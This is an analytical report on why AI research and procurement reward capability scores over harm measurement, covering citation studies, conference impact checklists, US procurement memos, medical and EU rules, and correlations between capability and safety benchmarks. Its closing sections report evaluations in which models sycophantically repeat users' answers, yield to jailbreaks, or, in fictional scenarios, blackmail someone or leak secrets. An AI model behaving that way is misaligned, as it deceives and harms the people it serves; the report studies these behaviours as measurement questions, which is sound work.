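Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises a model's score on a well-known coding benchmark from 80 to 84 per cent. The authors can state the result in one sentence, and reviewers can check it in one table and compare it with earlier results that used the same tasks and scoring rule. If the paper instead reports that the method makes the model's medical advice less dangerous, reviewers also have to check how the authors measured danger. Reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so authors have a reason to prefer the coding score.

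Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position* that researchers judge empirical work mainly by its effect on "a single number on a widely recognized test set", and asks reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it sets no record. In another paper titled *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who compares machine learning to a huge search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". They add that safety is poorly suited to this approach because safety has no ready-made answer key, though this is less true of insecure code than of medical advice.

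Both papers argue from examples, and neither measures how often reviewers reject work for not setting a record. One example points the other way. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

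### What highly cited papers valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on what the field rewards. The study covered the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It recorded every quality presented as desirable in each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion.

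| What the authors did | Papers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96 |
| Valued generalisation (working well on new cases) | 89 |
| Valued efficiency | 84 |
| Valued novelty | 77 |
| Explained how the project met a societal need | 15 |
| Discussed negative potential | 1 |

A second paper mentioned that negative effects were possible, and the other 98 did not refer to them at all.

These figures are dated, since the newest papers in the sample are from 2019, before NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the impact of their work and before chatbots reached the public. Birhane and colleagues also skipped the sections that describe experiments, so they could have missed a harm metric that appeared only there.

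The sample also cannot show that citations reward performance, because it contains no rarely cited papers for comparison. If performance were valued in 96 per cent of rarely cited papers too, it would not explain why some papers attract more citations than others. The figures are better evidence of what authors expect reviewers to value because, as Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write conference papers to win reviewers' approval.

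Nobody seems to have repeated this coding on newer papers. The closest study is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), an automated analysis that uses word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. The values include performance, societal implications, and a combined category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Computer vision abstracts emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty, which were also among the top values in the older list. Across the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade.

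This is a weak test of whether researchers now pay more attention to harm. Abstracts are short, and authors rarely use them for caveats. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic methods on their own sample and found that these missed values authors had expressed subtly.

### Do safety papers get fewer citations?

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models released between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks cover jailbreaks, false statements, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Two researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs.

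Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39 per cent) ran without changes. Four had no public repository, and 44 per cent of the other 27 ran unchanged. Nine more benchmarks ran after repairs, usually to fix mismatched software versions or nonexistent file paths. Getting a benchmark to run took about two hours on average, even for people who knew the subject. Someone who wants to add a safety result to a paper on another topic may therefore spend an afternoon just getting the benchmark to run. Chu and colleagues did not test capability benchmarks, which may be just as hard to run.

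They then found that citations per day correlated most strongly with the prominence of the best-known author, measured by the h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The correlation was 0.71. Standard measures of code quality had no significant correlation with citations.

Benchmarks with ready-to-run code also had more citations than those with no accessible code. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks whose code worked immediately and those whose code needed repairs. Benchmark makers therefore have a reason to publish their code, but much less reason to make it reliable. Prominent authors may also attract citations because their work is better, and the study could not separate the effect of quality from that of reputation.

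The researchers compared the 31 benchmark papers with 382 others on the same three safety topics and found no significant difference in citations. That suggests safety researchers don't lose citations by building a benchmark instead of, for example, inventing a new attack. But all 413 papers are about safety, so the comparison can't show whether capability papers are cited more.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, makes a broader comparison using data to the end of 2023. The average article on AI safety had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. By this measure, safety researchers got more credit per article than AI researchers in general, although safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

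An average can hide a very uneven distribution. If 99 papers have 10 citations each and one has 1,810, the average is 28. Citations are probably somewhat concentrated here too, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracked. ETO also defines safety very broadly, and "the average AI article" includes many minor papers that have little to do with benchmarks.

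Even so, the ETO figures make it hard to argue that citations penalise safety research in general. A narrower penalty could still exist in applied fields. Checking for one would require matching safety and capability benchmarks by field, release date and author prominence, then comparing their citations.

### Impact statements and checklists

NeurIPS tried to change what authors write about by requiring every 2020 paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words, and 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". Authors used words related to "positive" somewhat more often than words related to "negative".

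Applied researchers took the statements more seriously than most. Only 2 per cent of applied papers opted out, compared with 25 per cent of theory papers. The statements in the 12 health papers averaged 265 words, the longest of any applied area if one excludes the 4,337-word statement in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. Describing possible harm is very different from measuring it, but these researchers evidently had something to say when the conference asked.

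In 2021 NeurIPS made the statement optional and introduced a checklist. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's papers for discussions of impact and found them in 32.9 per cent (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022). They searched for key phrases, so they may have missed some discussions. They read 12 of the papers without a match and found no discussion in any of them, but with a sample that small, as many as 22 per cent of the unmatched papers could still contain one. The true share would then be about 48 per cent, still a steep fall from the year before.

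Liu and colleagues also read a random sample of 231 statements. Although the conference had asked about negative effects, 36 per cent discussed positive ones. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 5 described something the authors had already done about it.

| Papers | What the conference required | Share that addressed impact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited papers, 2008–2019 | No statement | 2% mentioned negative effects |
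| NeurIPS 2020 | A statement | 90% wrote one |
| NeurIPS 2021 | A checklist, with a statement optional | 33% discussed impact |
| EMNLP 2025 | A checklist, with the answers made public | At most 47% reported discussing risks |

The rows measure slightly different things, so small differences between them mean little. The big changes closely follow changes in the rules, as most authors wrote something while it was required and most stopped once the requirement ended.

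The last row comes from *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), which analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Authors who answer "No" to a question are supposed to explain why, but 44.9 per cent of the explanations that Jinnath and Zhao examined were blank or no longer than ten words. Counting words is a crude test, since ten words are sometimes enough. Some "Yes" answers were no better, because they pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical problems.

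All of these papers had already passed review, so an unhelpful answer about risk did not keep them out. Under the NeurIPS form reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), organisers will reject a paper without a checklist before review, but answering "No" or "NA" is generally "not grounds for rejection". ICML tells reviewers to consider, among other factors, whether a paper discusses negative impacts.

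There are good reasons for such leniency. A proof about optimisation may have no foreseeable victims, and requiring its author to name some would lead to invented harms. But authors have little incentive to run an experiment to answer a question they can dismiss without penalty.

Raising a concern can even seem risky. From 2021, NeurIPS could reject papers on ethical grounds, and reviewers could send a paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Liu and colleagues found 50 such papers with public reviews and report that another 215 were rejected. At most 19 per cent of the papers with an ethics review were therefore accepted, compared with the usual 20 to 30 per cent at the big conferences. The gap is small, and reviewers may have flagged weaker papers, but an author who sees those numbers might still decide to say less about possible harm.

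Checklists seem to work better for technical details. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to language conferences from 2020 and 2021, where authors had to state on a checklist whether they reported details such as running time and the number of parameters. They found signs that authors reported more of these details after the checklist was introduced. Submissions with more "Yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, although those with "Yes" for every item did worse than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues think reviewers were judging the papers rather than the checklist answers.

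*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34 per cent of reviewers in the first NeurIPS reproducibility programme found answers to the reproducibility checklist useful for evaluating a submission. Authors usually know their model's running time already and can report it in a minute, but they would need a new study to report how often the model gives dangerous advice.

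### Tracks for benchmarks

New harm benchmarks often need new data, such as the thousands of physician ratings behind NOHARM. In the sample that Magnusson and colleagues studied, submissions with new data were 5.1 percentage points less likely to be accepted than the others, when the overall acceptance rate was about 39 per cent. Poor reporting did not explain the gap. They suspect that reviewers value new models over new data, although datasets may also be harder to reproduce. New capability benchmarks would face the same disadvantage, but a researcher with a new model can avoid it by using an existing capability benchmark.

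NeurIPS has run a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, with reviewers who expect that kind of paper. In 2026 it renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets and declared evaluation a scientific subject in its own right. The call for papers includes stress-testing and auditing in its definition of evaluation, so there is ample scope for work on harm. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as other NeurIPS papers, according to the track's FAQ, so researchers can list a benchmark paper on a CV as a NeurIPS publication, just as they would a paper on a new model.

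The track also asks for more documentation than it used to. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset submission whose machine-readable description lacks "responsible AI" information. This information may help later users spot a dataset's problems, but providing it doesn't require measuring what a model does with the data.

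No one appears to have measured whether the track has increased safety work. It has at least not excluded such work, since safety was well represented in the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected partly from NeurIPS 2025.

A track like this gives credit for making a benchmark. Running an existing safety benchmark on a new model is useful but not novel, so researchers who want a publication do better to build their own. This could help explain why there are 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and no common standard. Capability researchers have the same incentive to build new tests, but they also gain from reusing a popular one, since a high score on it can be enough to justify a paper.

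### Safety research and the applied fields

Defenders of the conferences can reply that they now publish a lot of safety work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The share about safety rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, which doesn't yet include that year's NeurIPS.

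Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers without ties to the safety organisations or funders on the post's list. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such ties. By 2026, about 16 per cent did (150 of the 954 whose text the project could retrieve). The newcomers seem to find safety work worthwhile, but safety's growing share of accepted papers does not prove that reviewers favour it, because researchers may be submitting more of it.

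The papers are mostly about the behaviour and inner workings of general-purpose models.

| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| All 17 topics | 2,328 |

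None of the 17 topics is specific to medicine, software or any other applied field. Some papers on harm in those fields may be missing from the total because the project classed reliability and fairness separately. A study of dosing errors, for example, might count as reliability. So the figures don't show that the conferences neglect such harm, but the growth they record is mainly in other subjects.

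Specialised venues could make the separation worse. A security researcher can publish a test of AI-written code where other security researchers will read it, while the developer of a coding method sends a paper reporting pass rates to reviewers who expect them. Each can publish without using the other's measure. That would fit Kadam's finding that few coding studies measured any quality besides correctness and the one they targeted.

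A similar separation appears within papers. Authors at EMNLP had to say where their papers addressed each checklist item. Jinnath and Zhao found that the answers about human participants mostly pointed to sections that the technical answers did not cite. Readers interested in the method could skip those sections without missing anything about the results.

Capability and safety results compete for space in a paper. Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because a tight page limit forces authors to decide what matters most. The NeurIPS checklist doesn't count towards the limit, so authors lose no space by filling it in, but a full experiment on harm may have to replace another result. Researchers could test whether this matters by checking whether authors at conferences that raised their page limits used the extra pages to report harm or to add more capability scores.

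## What do buyers and regulators ask AI suppliers to show?

AI companies need customers more than citations, so their testing depends partly on what customers and governments ask for. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is typical, buyers and regulators could get more safety testing by insisting on it. Many already ask about safety, but they rarely ask for a harm rate they could compare across products.

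### Ten interviews about testing

Reuel and colleagues interviewed the employee and nine other people in autumn 2025. Five of the ten worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society group, so only half could describe a company's decisions from the inside. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and showed them graphs of the trends in reporting before asking for explanations. People who see a decline on a graph may suggest a reason even if they don't know one. The interviews were also about social impacts such as bias and pollution, not dangerous medical advice or insecure code.

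Still, the answers suggest why a company might run a test and keep the result private. One company employee said that firms run evaluations to comply with the law and reduce risk. Another said that firms don't report environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". A company worried about both risk and its reputation has reason to run tests and withhold the results, which would fit the large private test suites and sparse public results developers now have.

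Customers' worries also influence which harms get attention. A university researcher said that businesses focus on toxic output because it could damage their reputation, and that they care less about bias and unequal performance. Sensitive content was also the most consistently reported of the seven impacts, which fits this account. But the most embarrassing harm may not be the most dangerous. For example, nobody may notice that a hospital chatbot failed to recommend a blood test, even though it could make the news for insulting a patient.

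Reuel and colleagues write that people choosing a model commonly rely on its published results, partly because reading them takes no computing power, but they did not interview or survey buyers. Researchers could ask hospitals and companies which results they read before their last purchase, or use sales data to check whether demand for a model changes when it moves up or down a leaderboard. Without such evidence, the idea that high scores help sell models is a plausible assumption. Suppliers seem to share it, judging by how prominently they advertise their scores.

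### Why publish a high score but not a harm rate?

A developer can expect good publicity for announcing a score of 90 per cent on a coding benchmark, but bad publicity for announcing that its model gives dangerous advice in 3 per cent of medical cases, even if all its rivals do worse. An injured patient's lawyer could also use the 3 per cent figure to argue that the company knew about the danger. Failing to test carries legal risks too, since a court may ask why a company ignored an obvious hazard, but a company can reduce that risk by testing privately.

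In theory, competition could force companies to publish their safety test results. Suppose five suppliers sell medical advice systems with severe-error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and buyers know that all five have run the same test. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each system has the average rate, 3 per cent. The suppliers at 1 and 2 per cent therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 4 per cent for the remaining three, so the supplier at 3 per cent publishes too. The supplier at 4 per cent follows, because buyers would otherwise assume 4.5 per cent. Buyers can then infer that the last supplier's rate is 5 per cent, even if it doesn't publish.

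This reasoning fails if publishing is costly. Suppose bad press and lawsuits from publishing would hurt sales as much as an extra 2.5 points on the error rate. Publishing lowers the rate that buyers assume for the safest supplier by only 2 points, from 3 per cent to 1, so even that supplier does better by staying silent. The reasoning also fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent supplier has run the test, or if each supplier uses a different test. Both problems are common with AI safety results. They are less serious for capability results, because many developers report the same few benchmarks and a missing score is easier to spot.

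A buyer or regulator can change these incentives by requiring every supplier to report results from the same test. The safest supplier is then no longer at a disadvantage for being the only one to publish an error rate.

Some results also come too late for buyers to use. Reuel and colleagues found that developers tended to report on social impacts more thoroughly after a model's release than at release. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

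### What US federal agencies have to ask for

The US government is a large customer that publishes its purchasing rules. Most of its main rules for buying AI are in memos by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including diagnosis, hiring and many police uses.

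Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the results expected in real use and write an assessment of its expected benefits and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for adverse effects, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal decisions. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

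These requirements have survived a change of government. Friedler (2026) finds that the memo keeps much of its Biden-era predecessor, including the rule that agencies must comply or stop using the AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that some entries were dropped from the list of high-impact uses, covering election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.

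Small, short pilots do not have to meet the full requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency normally has to publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it.

Under *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, agencies must test proposed products as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, they must choose their own data, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use. Keeping test data from vendors is a good defence against the contamination that made OpenAI abandon SWE-bench Verified. Contracts must also let agencies monitor a system's performance, risks and effectiveness.

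A hidden test can still use a poor scoring rule. The memo leaves agencies to decide how to weigh different errors, so an agency could compare two medical systems only by their number of right answers and buy the more dangerous one. The memo also excludes national security systems and common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), tells agencies to request four things from language model vendors: an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback, and a model, system or data card. Vought notes that these cards often include identified risks and benchmark scores, but sets no minimum list of tests. A developer that leaves harm out of its card can therefore submit that card to the government unchanged. Agencies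 that buy through a reseller may learn even less, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being lenient about existing contracts. Agencies only have to add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

M-26-04 implements a presidential order against "woke AI", so it targets untruthful answers and ideological bias. Agencies may ask for the results of bias tests, and Vought gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. That test would not show whether a diagnostic system misses more cancers in women than in men. A powerful buyer can increase testing for one kind of bias while making suppliers less willing to report another. One company employee interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said the company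 downplayed bias "given the current political climate".

The newest of these rules is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier. The government may run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse.

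| Rule | Performance | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on using AI | Testing before use, with expected benefits | Impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact uses |
| M-25-22, on buying AI | Tests of competing products where practicable | Monitoring of risks, with M-25-21's safeguards written into contracts |
| M-26-04, on language models | Developer's card, which often has benchmark scores | Developer's card, which often lists risks; bias results optional |
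| GSA clause | Notice if performance gets worse | Notice if safeguards weaken or bias rises; government may test for safety |

The GSA clause treats worse safety and worse performance alike, which counts against the claim that buyers care only about capability. But the seven-day rule covers only changes, so a supplier doesn't have to report safeguards that were weak from the start.

None of the three memos names a safety or capability benchmark, or sets a maximum harm rate. This is sensible, since one test could hardly suit both a tax chatbot and a system for diagnosing cancer. But it means each agency has to choose or build its own test, and agencies vary in how well they can do that.

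### How well agencies follow the rules

M-25-21 and M-26-04 still influence agencies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers standard contract language for M-26-04 in October 2026. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

Work to carry out the older memo has been uneven. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026). Some of those uses may be harmless. More worryingly, FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the agency's high-impact models. Where a record is missing, someone may still have done the check,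 but an outsider can't confirm it.

Agencies also have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general wants the agency to classify such uses better. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That reading is defensible if the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. But a rushed manager may follow that output most of the time, and the extra testing requirements would still not apply.

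Even agencies that want to comply may lack the staff to do so. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture on the difficulty of maintaining human oversight with a smaller workforce. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security has failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards for disclosing how it uses AI.

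These reports cover a handful of agencies, and auditors and critics look for failures, so the reports don't establish how often federal AI causes harm. They do suggest that a supplier can't assume an agency will check its safety evidence closely, which weakens the incentive to produce good evidence.

### Medical and European rules

Medical regulators have demanded evidence of safety for much longer than AI buyers have. In the United States, makers of higher-risk medical devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their products are safe and effective, and must report deaths and serious injuries once a device is on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from these rules if it gives recommendations to health professionals, doesn't analyse medical images, and lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on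 them.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor could check the program's advice, not on how often that advice is dangerous. A program that makes a severe error in 20 per cent of cases could qualify as easily as one that does so in 1 per cent. Lawmakers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but doctors may catch a smaller share of them as programs become more reliable.

DCB0129, a safety standard from England's National Health Service (NHS), requires a maker of health software to appoint a clinician as safety officer and keep a log of the ways the product could hurt a patient. For each hazard, the maker rates the severity and likelihood and records what it has done to reduce the risk. This log is much closer to what a hospital needs to know than an exam score is. But the maker estimates the likelihoods, and two companies may judge the same hazard differently, so a hospital can't easily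 use their logs to rank products.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as many hiring tools and medical devices, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Other articles require them to identify and reduce risks to health and safety, warn users about foreseeable dangers, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

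Under the EU AI Act, buyers would get a number for accuracy but often only a description of the risks. The Act doesn't dictate which accuracy metric to use, so a supplier could choose one that reflects harm, such as the share of cancers missed, or choose overall accuracy, which doesn't show that share. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

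A high capability score can also subject a developer to more regulation. Reuel and colleagues note that Article 51 of the same Act uses benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers of these models have additional duties.

### Approval in stages

A regulator could also approve a medical AI system on terms that depend on what happens to patients rather than on a benchmark score. Suppose a regulator let a company's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, on condition that physicians checked its work in stages:

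| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription in advance |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The early stages would both protect patients and produce evidence, but they couldn't rule out rare errors. A system with no serious errors in its first 100 patients could still have a serious-error rate of about 3 per cent, even if the reviewers caught every mistake.

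The regulator could also limit how severe a mistake can be. If the AI could choose only treatments applied to the skin, it could not prescribe isotretinoin capsules, which treat severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. That restriction would not raise the system's score on a benchmark of prescribing skill, and might even lower it, because the system would never prescribe the strongest drug.

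This approach suits common, mild conditions. It would be harder to justify for chest pain, where a single error among the first few hundred patients could be fatal. In that case, it would be worth running a laboratory test for dangerous advice before any patient took part. The evidence would also cover only one product. Other buyers would learn more from it if the regulator published how often physicians changed a prescription and why.

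### Do buyers prefer capability?

US agencies, the NHS and European regulators all require some evidence about risk in their written rules. These rules give little support to the idea that buyers care only about capability.

Buyers can also push suppliers towards fewer safeguards. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a dispute in early 2026 in which the Pentagon reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". All federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology. The dispute was over limits on use rather than test results, so it is weak evidence of whether agencies prefer accurate systems to safe ones. Other suppliers could still conclude that they may lose a very large customer if they restrict how their models are used.

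A more common problem may be that safety requirements are pass-or-fail. A supplier has to provide a card or a hazard log, and once the buyer accepts it, a better safety record may give the supplier no further advantage. If buyers then choose on price and performance, suppliers have a reason to keep improving those and to do only enough on safety to pass. Under M-26-04, an agency can use a vendor's disclosures to compare offers only if it has made them part of the selection criteria.

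M-25-22 also lets agencies reward safety directly by linking payments to measured results. A veterans' hospital could pay a supplier more for reducing severe errors from 5 per cent of cases to 1 per cent. It would first need a test that counts severe errors, and enough cases to tell a real improvement from chance. With 500 cases before and 500 after, a fall from 25 errors to 5 would be strong evidence that the system had improved.

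## Does a higher capability score already mean less harm?

The most capable system may also be the safest. Many harms are errors, such as missed cancers and car crashes, and more capable systems make fewer errors. If this holds generally, developers and buyers can put capability first, and a separate safety benchmark adds little.

The argument depends on how often an error is dangerous:

dangerous errors per case = error rate × share of errors that are dangerous

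If one error in ten is dangerous whichever system makes it, the more accurate system also makes fewer dangerous errors. A system that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases would make a dangerous error in 2 per cent of them, and one that is wrong in 5 per cent would make a dangerous error in 0.5 per cent. A safety benchmark would still show how large the danger is, but it would rank the systems differently only if the dangerous share of errors differed enough between them. This reasoning also doesn't cover harm that involves no error, as when a model writes working malware for a criminal.

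### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more capable models do better on safety tests. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MedQA and a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. They used this sum as each model's capability score, and it captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table.

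Next they compared the capability score with each safety test, reversing some tests so that a higher number always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

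The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with the capability score is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
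| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answers correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill a gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
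| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability scores. Tests of knowledge, including knowledge of ethics, generally did, while tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks mostly did not. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and on WMDP. The results were similar when Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with an estimate of training compute. A developer could therefore raise several of these safety scores just by training a larger model.

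Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous and half are clear, which may help explain why its rankings so closely resembled reasoning rankings in the study by Desai and colleagues. BBQ's creators included the clear questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure, according to Ren and colleagues.

The choice of metric can also turn a safety test into a capability test. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it has two parts:

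Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is 60 per cent confident in every answer, and right 60 per cent of the time, has no calibration error, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score, although it gives a doctor no warning about the tenth of its answers that are wrong. Ren and colleagues found that good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU across chat models. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they measured only the calibration error.

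### Two ways to read a high correlation

A critic can say that a test like TruthfulQA gives companies an easy way to look responsible. A defender of capability can answer that if truthfulness improves with every larger model, general progress is already solving the problem. Ren and colleagues accept much of that answer. They suggest that safety researchers work on the problems that persist as models become more capable, and leave the others to general progress. But they reject the idea that greater capability makes AI safer overall, because more capable models also know more that could help someone build a weapon.

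A high correlation between capability and safety doesn't show that the harm is small. If five models give dangerous advice in 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30 per cent of cases, and the more capable ones always do better, the correlation is 1. A buyer could pick the safest of the five by capability alone and still get a system too dangerous to use.

The models also ranged widely in size, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion for Mixtral 8x22B. Rankings usually agree more when the models differ this much. A hospital choosing between this year's three best models can't assume that the same correlation holds among them.

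None of the tests covered insecure code or medical advice. NOHARM found that safety correlated moderately with two general capability tests but not significantly with MedQA, so capability only partly predicts safe medical advice.

### Patterns that disappeared with more models

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit of agent benchmarks, applied a similar check to newer models. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was strong when the metric gave credit for spotting unsafe records and weak when it measured only how often models correctly cleared safe ones. The latter correlation fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

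The researchers also thought they had found a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records as safe on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Anyone who compares the few models in a product launch could easily find such a pattern by chance.

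Capability predicted some behaviours but not others. The researchers combined scores on MMLU and GPQA and found a correlation of 0.60 with how often agents completed ordinary customer-service tasks. In fictional situations where models could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more capable models at first seemed to behave worse (−0.44 among 21 models), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 among 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as they added more models. These changes could be due to chance, so capability seems to be a poor guide to jailbreak resistance or behaviour in the fictional situations.

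The developer seemed to matter more. After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of it in jailbreaks. Each company had only a few models in the sample, and the knowledge tests may have missed relevant abilities. Still, the result suggests that training choices affect safety even among equally capable models.

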